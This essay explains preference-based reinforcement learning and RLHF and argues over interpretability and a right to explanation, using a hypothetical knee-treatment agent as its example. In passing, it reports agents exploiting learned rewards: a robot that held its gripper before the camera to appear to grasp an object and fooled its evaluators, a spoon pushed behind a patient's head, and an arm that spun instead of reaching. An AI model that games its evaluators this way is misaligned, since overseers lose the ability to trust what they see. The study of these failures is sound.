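# Why agents trained from human preferences should be interpretable, and what ethical AI requires of them

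## How an agent learns from human preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, reaches a new situation and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Normally a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that gives each situation or action its number, such as one point for every enemy ship destroyed and minus one for every crash. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), people instead look at examples of the agent's behaviour and pick the ones they like better, and an algorithm infers the goal from their choices.

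Developers have used learning from human preferences to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbots such as ChatGPT. The method is unusual because nobody writes down the agent's goal, which is usually stored in a neural network as a very long list of numbers. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether such an agent should be interpretable, meaning roughly that people can understand how it reaches its outputs, and about what that would require. The answers depend largely on which part of the agent one wants to understand.

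### Why people choose instead of writing rules

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot scrambling an egg to show what goes wrong with hand-written goals. The reward function would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what formula would describe a scrambled egg. A programmer can write a rough one, but the agent will then maximise that formula even if the egg doesn't get scrambled. A person could instead demonstrate the task, but this works badly when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one.

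People can still recognise good behaviour when they see it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same research, describes teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the resulting backflip was not graceful. They got a better-looking one by training the robot with a reward function learned from about 900 choices between pairs of video clips, which took an evaluator less than an hour. Unlike the learned function, though, the hand-written one has the advantage of being half a dozen lines of code that a programmer can read to see what it rewards, which is rotating backwards, and more so at greater height.

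In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) give two reasons to ask people for comparisons instead of scores. Comparing two things takes little mental effort or expertise, and the answers tend to vary less because the person doesn't have to keep a fixed scale in mind. Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons make better training data. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari video games.

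Evaluators can misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved this behavior, and the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. But an agent trained this way still learns from what people believe they see, even when they are mistaken.

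### The procedure

Earlier researchers had already trained agents from preferences, mostly on small problems or with reward functions built out of features that a person had coded by hand. Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep learning, where large neural networks do the work. Their procedure goes like this:

1. The agent acts in its environment and produces trajectories, which are recorded sequences of situations and the agent's actions in them. The rule by which it picks its actions is its policy, here a neural network that starts out more or less random.
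2. An annotator, the person whose choices become training data, watches two clips from those trajectories, each one to two seconds long. The annotator picks the better clip, calls them equal or declares them impossible to compare. The last kind of answer goes in the bin.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, takes in a situation and an action and puts out a number. An algorithm adjusts this network until its numbers fit the choices collected so far.
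4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible.

These steps all run at the same time. As the policy improves, it produces new kinds of behaviour, annotators judge clips of it, and the reward model changes to fit their judgments. When the researchers collected choices only at the start of training, training went wrong in odd ways. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

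To save annotators' time, the researchers also selected which clips to show them. They trained several reward models on different samples of the annotators' choices, then showed annotators the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

The method needed little human labour. Contractors took three to five seconds per question, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 choices, without seeing the true reward function, did nearly as well as agents trained on it. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 choices. In one, Qbert, the agent never got past the first level when real people gave the feedback, possibly because very short clips of that game are confusing.

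### From choices to numbers

Step 3 needs a bridge between "the annotator picked the first clip" and a numerical reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip to get its return, R₁ for the first and R₂ for the second. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

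P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two options have returns of 2 and 1, the probability of preferring the first is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. With equal returns it is 50%, and with returns of 5 and 1 it is about 98%. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The algorithm fits the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made. For each choice, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. In the example with returns of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first clip and 1.31 if the annotator picked the second. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the choices, so a choice that the model gave a low probability has a larger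 effect on the adjustments.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that an annotator answers at random one time in ten. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, however large the gap. Without this allowance, one accidental wrong answer on an easy pair could distort the fit.

The formula makes a reward model hard to interpret because only the difference between returns matters. If two clips have returns of 102 and 101, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first is 73%, the same as for returns of 2 and 1. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. The annotator also judges whole clips without giving a reason, so the algorithm has to infer which moments led to the choice. It can get this wrong and still predict choices well. Researchers use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a reward model predicts choices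 well but produces bad behaviour when an agent maximises it.

### The same procedure for language models

RLHF has the same structure, with text in place of video. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. The policy is the language model, and a trajectory is a prompt together with the model's response.

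The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses. GPT-3 learned to imitate these, which gave later training a decent starting point. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this method collects them quickly. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula again to fit a reward model with six billion adjustable numbers to those comparisons, then trained the language model to maximise the reward model's output.

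The reward model gives the whole response one score instead of scoring each step. Training also subtracts a penalty from that score as the model being trained drifts from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for a learned reward leads the model to responses where that reward is wrong.

The training worked well enough that people preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. Even within that group, two contractors who compared the same responses agreed only about 73% of the time.

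According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, the single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, and the annotator's culture and psychology. If one response scores higher than another, nobody can tell from the score alone whether it was more accurate or just longer.

By 2026, training with verifiable rewards is a widely used alternative to RLHF. A program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests, so no learned reward model is needed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach for reasoning models and for systems that carry out tasks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model whose training problems can all be checked this way, gives a practical reason for the approach: a separate reward model adds noise that could drown out the training signal.

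Developers still use preference training because no program can check whether an explanation is clear. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still rely on large amounts of it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, still includes an RLHF stage but uses an existing reward model and collects no new human choices. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a leading commercial model, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. This single phrase in a disclosure form shows that the practice continues, but not how much it shapes the model.

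### Four things one might explain

In the Atari racing game Enduro, the player normally scores by overtaking other cars. Christiano and colleagues used roughly 1,300 human choices to train an agent to stay level with the other cars instead. It did so for much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted its driving. A request to explain why the agent drives this way would be ambiguous.

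One answer concerns the preference data, meaning who made the choices, what instructions they had and which clips they picked. This can explain a lot without anybody inspecting a neural network. In another of the experiments, with a simulated walking robot called Ant, choices made by human contractors trained the agent better than artificial choices computed from the true reward, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

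A different answer concerns what the reward model scores highly. In Enduro, that should be driving alongside another car, but it could also be something that just happened to appear in the preferred clips, such as a daytime sky.

The policy is the agent's general way of driving, such as braking when it pulls ahead and accelerating when it falls behind. A policy can be poor even when the reward model is sound, just as a student can fail an exam that has a good marking scheme. A person may only want an explanation of a single decision, such as why the car braked at a particular moment, and "it was about to overtake" might be enough.

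The reward model and the policy can fail separately. If the car swerves when the background changes, developers can't tell which one is at fault just by watching. The reward model may be giving the wrong scores in unfamiliar scenery, in which case the developers need more choices from annotators. Or the scores may be right and the policy may not be able to handle the change, in which case it needs more training.

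Some language models don't have all four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on people's choices without first building a reward model. This makes training simpler but leaves no separate reward model to inspect.

### What counts as an explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs, so it depends on the person. A programmer can understand the half-dozen lines of code for the backflip fairly well, but almost nobody else can.

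An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system did something or what it was trained to do. For example, "The car braked because it was about to overtake" explains a decision. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) recommends different explanations for different audiences: a specialist building an agent may need an exhaustive one for deep inspection, while the eventual user needs one that is fast, clear and concise.

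Developers can help people understand a reward model in two broad ways. The first is to make the model intrinsically interpretable, which means building it in a form that people can read directly. A reward model for the racing game might consist of a single question, whether another car is within one length, with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. Bewley and Lecue build their reward models as trees of such questions. Most developers instead use neural networks, which Bewley and Lecue call "notoriously opaque to scrutiny". People can't read these models directly, so the second way is to produce a post hoc explanation, an account of the model made after it is built. For example, a developer might run the finished reward model on a thousand frames of the game and report that its average reward is 0.9 when a car is alongside and 0.1 when none is.

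A saliency map is a post hoc explanation in the form of a picture that marks the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. A researcher can make a simple one for a frame of the racing game by altering each small patch in turn, recording how much the predicted reward changes, and colouring the patches that changed it most. If the neighbouring car is coloured, the reward model is probably responding to it.

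An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output, and many plausible explanations don't. For example, someone might explain a reward of 0.9 by pointing to the neighbouring car. If the reward stays at 0.9 when the car is erased from the image but falls to 0.2 when the sky is darkened, the explanation is wrong, because the model was responding to the sky. Retzlaff and colleagues list this kind of test, in which a single feature is deleted, as one way to measure what they call fidelity.

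The one-question reward model needs no such test, because the rule people read is the same rule that produces the reward. But the policy trained on it can still be a neural network, in which case people may not be able to tell why the car braked.

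## The view that affected people are owed an explanation

Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, argue that interpretability should be a first principle of PbRL. Presumably they mean that researchers should design for it from the start, as they already do for good performance. The argument takes up one paragraph of a paper that is mostly about a method for choosing which situations to use when explaining a reward model. Laid out step by step, it goes roughly like this:

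1. PbRL is promising for applications in which an agent serves people or shares control with them.
2. Users won't trust an agent that can't explain its behaviour.
3. Ethical AI has to be interpretable.
4. When an agent learns behaviour that nobody intended, developers can track down the problem faster if they can interpret the agent.
5. The usual form of PbRL stores what it learns from people's choices in a deep neural network, which people can't read.

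Conclusion: researchers should treat interpretability as a basic requirement of PbRL.

Trust, ethics and finding faults are separate reasons for this conclusion, and any one of them might be enough on its own. They also concern different people. A hospital may want its patients to trust an agent. The patients may have a moral claim to an explanation from the hospital, whether or not it cares about their trust. The engineers who look for faults may need information that no patient could use.

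Zhang and Kashima write that interpretability is "even mandatory for ethical AI", but they give very little argument for this premise. They cite a series of actions by the European Parliament and the European Commission since 2017, including the Commission's 2021 proposal to make transparency compulsory for high-risk systems. A law can show that legislators wanted transparency, but not that they were right to want it, or what a developer owes to whom. It would be unfair to expect a full moral theory from a machine learning paper, but the premise needs one. Philosophers have offered arguments for it, but their arguments support a somewhat different conclusion from Zhang and Kashima's.

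### A patient asks why

Suppose a hospital uses PbRL to train an agent that recommends treatments for worn knees. (The example and its numbers are made up.) Each trajectory is a patient's month-by-month history of symptoms, test results and treatments. Twelve clinicians compared pairs of histories and picked the one they thought had gone better. The hospital fitted a reward model to their choices and trained the agent on it.

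A tiler with a bad knee hopes for a replacement joint. The agent recommends physiotherapy and advises against surgery. Her doctor goes along with this, and she asks why. The hospital could draw its answer from at least four places:

- **The decision.** Her blood sugar is high. If it were normal, the agent would have recommended surgery.
- **The reward model.** It scores a history mainly on pain and complications. Whether the patient can kneel afterwards hardly affects the score.
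- **The preference data.** The clinicians compared 3,000 pairs of histories. Most of the patients had retired, and every history stopped a year after treatment began.
- **The annotators.** Eight of the clinicians were physicians and four were surgeons. No patients took part.

These explanations can all be true at once, but she can do different things with each. If she hears about her blood sugar, she can try to lower it and come back. If she hears how the reward model scores histories, she can object that she kneels for a living. She can also object to the one-year limit, because a history that short includes all the pain of recovering from an operation but leaves out most of the years in which she'd benefit from it. If she hears that only four of the twelve were surgeons, she has a reason to ask a surgeon for a second opinion.

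Most people would probably consider the answer about blood sugar to be "the explanation". That answer could be perfectly faithful, and she would still not know that the agent gives almost no weight to kneeling.

### Explicability

Zhang and Kashima rely on a moral principle that *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) calls explicability. The paper's committee of twelve experts compared six published sets of principles for AI, containing 47 principles in total. Most fitted under four headings already used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and acting justly. All six documents also called for people to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone accountable for them, and the committee made explicability a fifth principle to cover this.

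Explicability combines intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" Interpretability in Zhang and Kashima's sense covers only the first question. If the hospital replaced its reward model with a page of readable rules, the tiler still wouldn't know who had decided that kneeling doesn't matter.

According to Floridi and colleagues, explicability matters because people need it to apply the other principles. They can't tell whether an agent does good or harm unless they understand its effects. They can't make an informed choice to leave a decision to the agent unless they know how it would act in their place. If something goes wrong, they can't hold the right people responsible without some idea of why.

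Floridi and colleagues recommend that individuals be able to obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially after unwanted consequences. They leave the details of what an explanation must contain to industry-specific frameworks, which professional associations would help to write. Their recommendation therefore gives a hospital little help in deciding what to tell the tiler.

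On this argument, explanation is also valuable mainly as a means to other things. If the hospital showed by careful testing that its agent does far more good than harm, it would have less need of explanations to establish that. The argument from autonomy would still hold, because good average results for knee patients don't help the tiler find out whether the agent took account of what she cares about.

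### A moral right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a more detailed argument in *The Right to Explanation*. In one of her cases, Washington, D.C., introduced a model in 2009 to rate schoolteachers and used its ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

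For Vredenburgh, a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish a right, you have to show that it protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, that the alternatives protect that interest less well, and that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept the burdens it imposes.

The interest at stake is what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives around the rules, and challenge mistakes and unfair treatment. She thinks an institution with power over people who can't realistically avoid it is fair and legitimate only if they can do these things. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of them, because he never learns the charge against him or how the court works.

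Different parts of self-advocacy call for different explanations. Someone who wants to challenge a decision, or have a say in a proposed rule, needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. For the tiler, it might be "We don't operate on patients with high blood sugar, because their wounds are more likely to become infected." She could then ask whether the rule is sensible, or whether it applies to her.

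Someone who wants a better outcome next time needs a causal explanation, which combines the rule with general facts about what people can do to meet it. The hospital's first answer, that normal blood sugar would have changed the recommendation, comes close, but it only describes how the agent's output depends on its input. Vredenburgh wants facts about the outcomes themselves, such as what lowers the risk of infection after an operation. A patient who knows only what changes the output might improve her test result without getting healthier.

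People may need an explanation to see that a decision was wrong, although one could object that enough evidence would do. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Nobody ever gave Behm an explanation, so evidence seems to have been enough in his case. But most people don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't have known that a red score might be grounds for a complaint. They would need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant before they could see what was wrong with it.

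The harder problem is giving people useful explanations without an unreasonable amount of work. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and tailoring explanations to each person would take a huge amount of work. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules, plus free access to experts who can help them use it. Her example is an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments. It assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigns had publicised the general method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing the details of their own cases. In the same way, the tiler can make a reasonable objection as soon as she learns that the histories stop after a year. Her doctor would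 be the natural person to help her, but only if the doctor knows how the hospital trained the agent.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish a first principle for PbRL. The right applies only to institutions that people can't avoid and to high-stakes decisions. A hospital plausibly qualifies, but an agent that plays an Atari racing game doesn't. Vredenburgh also allows an institution to make decisions with a complex model and explain them with a simpler one, if the simpler one is accurate enough to be useful. She would rule out opaque methods where a high-stakes decision imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, and those people have no chance to understand how to meet the rules. So the argument supports a duty on certain institutions that use PbRL, which they could often fulfil with post hoc explanations.

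The right doesn't depend on a machine having made the decision, either. If a committee of surgeons had turned the tiler down without giving a reason, she would have the same complaint.

### Someone to argue with

An explanation won't help the tiler much if she has nobody to take it to. In the case of state benefits, Vredenburgh argues that a person can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process does little for people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

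The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has spelled out what people need in order to challenge a decision. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation, and three of them match the tiler's situation closely:

- A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language, so that the person can dispute them or change something about their own situation.
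- A data explanation covers the data behind a particular decision and the data used in training, including where it came from and who chose and recorded it. The person can then object that some of it is wrong or irrelevant.
- A responsibility explanation covers who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.

In PbRL, the annotators belong under both data and responsibility, since their choices are the training data and also set the agent's goal. But the hospital should handle complaints and answer for the result, because it selected the clinicians, wrote their instructions and deployed the agent. Each clinician only picked between pairs of histories, perhaps without knowing how the hospital would use the answers. The ICO asks organisations to give people a way to reach the team that carries out reviews, but doesn't require organisations to identify a specific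 person. Something similar seems right for annotators. The tiler needs to know the clinicians' specialities and what the hospital asked them to judge, but probably doesn't need their names.

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren write in *Lost in Translation* that, for the person affected by a decision, giving reasons also supports due process and acknowledges human agency. If the tiler had a heart condition that ruled out surgery whatever the agent recommended, no explanation would get her the operation. But if the hospital refused to explain, it would be treating her as someone to whom reasons don't matter, and that seems wrong even though the outcome would be the same. It would also be wrong to give her a made-up reason, however plausible it sounded.

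### Whose preferences did the agent learn?

Most of this would apply to any opaque system that recommended treatments. But in PbRL, the agent's goal comes from the judgments of particular people. Floridi and colleagues ask whether "we" are the patient who receives AI or the doctor who prescribes it. They answer that it depends on who "we" are, because a small number of people design systems that affect nearly everyone else. The knee example fits this description almost literally.

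The annotators may disagree with each other. The contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT often did, and there's no obvious reason why clinicians should be unanimous about knees. Suppose that they judged many pairs in which similar patients had either physiotherapy or surgery. The physicians preferred the physiotherapy history 80% of the time, and the surgeons preferred it 40% of the time. If every clinician judged the same number of pairs, physiotherapy won this share of the comparisons:

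(8 × 80% + 4 × 40%) / 12 ≈ 67%

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two returns is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one option to the other. Odds of two to one in favour of physiotherapy give a gap of about 0.69. If the hospital had asked only the surgeons, the odds would have been 40 to 60 and the gap about −0.41, so surgery would have had the higher return.

The agent then maximises the predicted return, so it recommends physiotherapy to all of these patients, rather than physiotherapy to two thirds and surgery to the rest. It would do so even if the gap were tiny. The reward model also doesn't show where the gap came from. If all twelve clinicians had individually preferred physiotherapy 67% of the time, the gap would be the same 0.69. A tiler who could read the reward model perfectly would therefore not discover that most surgeons' choices favoured surgery.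 She needs information about the data and the annotators to learn that.

The annotators may also disagree with the people the agent affects. Clinicians may be especially keen to avoid complications, while the tiler may accept a higher risk of infection for a better chance of going back to work. Even if the clinicians agreed completely and the reward model learned their preferences without error, it would reflect their priorities rather than the tiler's.

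PbRL also makes Vredenburgh's normative explanations hard to provide. Such an explanation has to include reasons in favour of the rule, but the clinicians only picked histories and never gave any reasons. The hospital might discover from the reward model that high blood sugar lowers the score, but it would then have to ask clinicians to defend this, and they might give reasons unrelated to their original choices. So a hospital could have a fully readable reward model and still be unable to give the tiler everything Vredenburgh thinks it owes her.

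The lack of written criteria also leads to an objection. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation. An explanation that serves self-advocacy has to be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (other people can check it). But in some areas, people have to discover what makes a decision good and can't specify it in advance. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these two requirements conflict with accuracy in such areas, so requiring full explanations would make the decisions worse. PbRL looks like a clear case, because people use it when they can't say in advance exactly what they want.

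If Cordasco and Véliz are right, their objection is a serious problem for anyone who demands a complete account of the reward model. It is a much weaker objection to telling the tiler who the annotators were, how often they disagreed, or that the histories stopped after a year. The hospital can disclose all this without changing the agent, so accuracy doesn't suffer. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that institutions sometimes owe full explanations on other grounds, namely legality, fairness and trust. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right more broadly because they think that cases in which only an explanation would secure something important are too rare to support it.

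Another response is to ask the affected people for their preferences first. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that queries users while it is generating human-readable policies. Users' preferences can cover how intuitive a policy is as well as how it performs. They tested the method on synthetic preferences in two environments, so it is not yet known how it would work with actual patients. Patients would also disagree with each other, since a retired patient and a tiler, for example, may want quite different things from a knee.

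### From building trust to owing an explanation

Zhang and Kashima's premise about trust supports a different conclusion from the moral arguments. They cite a 2008 paper by Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton on trust in adaptive agents, and add that an agent that can't explain its behaviour will seem like an inaccessible black box. If explanations do increase trust, the hospital has a reason to provide them, since patients who trust the agent are more likely to follow its recommendations. But this doesn't give patients a claim to explanations, because the hospital could hand out leaflets with pictures of smiling doctors instead if those built just as much trust.

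Trust can also be misplaced. Suppose instead that the deciding factor against surgery was the one-year limit on the histories, and that blood sugar played no part. The hospital runs a post hoc explanation tool, which wrongly identifies blood sugar as the reason. The tiler finds this convincing, so she trusts the agent and goes home to change her diet. The false explanation has deprived her of the chance to object to the real reason.

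Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* raises this worry about post hoc explanations in general. Such explanations only approximate how a model reaches its output, and the approximation gets less reliable as the model gets more complex, yet people may trust it anyway. The article concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. Vredenburgh recognises that a misleading simplification can give people an illusion of understanding, but she is more hopeful that free experts could handle many of the difficult cases. Their disagreement depends partly on how often bad explanations mislead people, which neither source measures.

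Honest explanations can reduce trust. If the hospital tells the tiler that none of the histories ran beyond a year, she will probably trust the agent less and see a surgeon. The hospital therefore has a reason to keep quiet if the point of explaining is to build trust, but if the point is to let her look after her own interests, this limit is one of the first things it should tell her.

A defender of the trust argument could reply that only warranted trust counts, meaning trust in an agent that deserves it. This argument is better and does require explanations to be faithful. But it relies on the idea that patients should be able to judge for themselves whether to depend on the agent, which is the argument from autonomy again. Warranted trust can also come from sources other than explanations. The hospital could publish how previous patients fared after following the agent's advice, and that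 might justify a good deal of trust, though the tiler still wouldn't know that kneeling had hardly counted.

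## The view that developers must see what the agent has learned

The engineers who built the hospital's agent would also want to know that kneeling hardly counts, since they may have meant it to count. Zhang and Kashima's argument about finding faults concerns developers like them. It doesn't depend on anyone's rights, and it applies equally to an agent that plays a racing game.

Tom Bewley, who develops readable reward models, argues that nobody can read the policies of most modern reinforcement learning agents, but people can at least read the goal if a programmer wrote the reward function. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), people usually can't read the goal either. In *Reward Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues write that this leaves developers in "yet murkier epistemic territory", where it is virtually impossible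 to understand why the agent learned a behaviour or whether that behaviour matches what people wanted.

A goal written in readable code can still be bad, as the hand-written reward for the backflip was, but the programmer can check the code for the reason.

An agent's goal may also be easier to read than its policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you know where you'll end up. They expect policies to become much more complicated as agents become more capable, while human goals stay about as complicated as they are now. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, reading the reward model will become more attractive over time.

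### The spoon behind the head

The best evidence for Bewley's worry comes from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), in which Tien, He and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

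Each task had a true reward function, which the researchers used in place of human annotators. They trained an expert agent on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time to produce 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. A program compared every pair and picked the trajectory with the higher true reward, which gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 error-free comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these, tested it on 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories, and used it to train agents.

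| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A developer who looked only at the accuracies would probably have been happy with all three reward models.

To check whether the low success rates came from bad policy training or bad reward models, the researchers also ran the reward models on the successful agents. In Feeding, the learned reward averaged 277 for the agent trained on it and only 124 for the agent trained on the true reward. The true reward averaged −27 and 129 for the same two agents. The policy had therefore maximised the learned reward well, but the learned reward was wrong. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. In HalfCheetah, a simulated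 running robot, the reward model trained on the full 52,326 comparisons gave the successful agent 816 and the agent trained on it 191, so the policy training was at fault.

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and sometimes kept moving it until the spoon was behind the patient's head. The true reward depended on the absolute distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward depended on the signed difference, which is negative on one side of the mouth and positive on the other.

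To see why this matters, let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in units of 10 centimetres, negative in front and positive beyond. The true reward for distance is then −|d|, and the learned one is roughly d. (This leaves out the other parts of the reward, such as whether the food ends up in the mouth, and the scale is made up.)

| Position of the spoon | d | Reward for absolute distance | Reward for signed distance |
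|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 cm in front | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm beyond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 20 cm beyond | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face. If an annotator compares a spoon 10 cm away with one 20 cm away, both rewards give a 73% chance of choosing the nearer spoon under the Bradley–Terry formula, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. The rewards differ only beyond the mouth. If the annotator compares a spoon at the mouth with one 10 cm past it, the absolute reward gives a 73% chance of choosing the spoon at the mouth, and the signed reward gives 27%.

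Few of the training trajectories went behind the head, because the expert had no reason to go there. If one test comparison in fifty depended on that region, a reward model could get all of those wrong and still score 98%. But an agent that maximises d will go to that region. The agent still fed the patient more than half the time, presumably because the spoon passes the mouth on the way.

### What the saliency maps revealed

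Tien and colleagues made saliency maps that show how much a slight increase in an input would raise or lower the predicted reward at each moment. In Feeding, the effect of d was almost always positive. With a correct reward, it would be positive while the spoon was in front of the face and negative once the spoon passed the mouth.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for its target. The map for its reward model showed a slight positive effect of spinning speed, which came from a weak correlation in the training data. A slight effect was enough because the arm could spin so fast. In an invented example, a reward of 0.05 points per unit of speed would give 10 points at a speed of 200. The scratching robot's reward model gave too much weight to the movements of two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

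These explanations are good and would help a developer decide what to fix. But the researchers knew the true reward, and they made each map from the behaviour of an agent they had already trained on the faulty one, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could have found the faults in advance. A map made only from ordinary feeding trajectories would have shown a positive effect of d in front of the face, which is correct there, so it might well have reassured people.

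Saliency maps can mislead in other ways. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) altered the score shown on the screen in the video game Amidar. Different alterations hurt the agent's performance by different amounts but produced similar maps. A map is therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for establishing what the agent has learned.

These shortcuts have several causes. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, helped a lot in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the spoon's position was relevant but the reward model used it wrongly. Random errors in the preferences also made the agents worse, even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high.

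### Shortcuts in later work

Research since 2024 has mostly built cleaner tests of the same problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks, each with a shortcut the agent could learn instead of the intended goal. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water coincides with success, even though the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere.

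Each experiment had five runs. A method's results depended mostly on how many of its runs ended up with the shortcut as the goal. The same procedure can therefore produce a sound reward model on one run and a faulty one on the next, so developers would need to check each reward model and not just the method.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a robot arm and two cubes. The preferred trajectory was always the one in which the arm handled the larger cube, and when the task was to pick the cube up, the larger cube was always red. A standard reward model predicted 98% of choices correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. For a model that took camera images as input, the swap reduced accuracy from 83% to 17%. Random guessing would get 50%, so this second model was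 mostly choosing by colour. Results improved when each choice came with a stated reason, though all the tests were in simulation.

Something similar can happen with language. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model trained to spot the odd one out among foods often did no better than chance on new categories, probably because it had learned a narrower rule, such as picking whatever was not a fruit.

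### Different rewards, same behaviour

These are good reasons to inspect reward models, but people may not understand what they find, because very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

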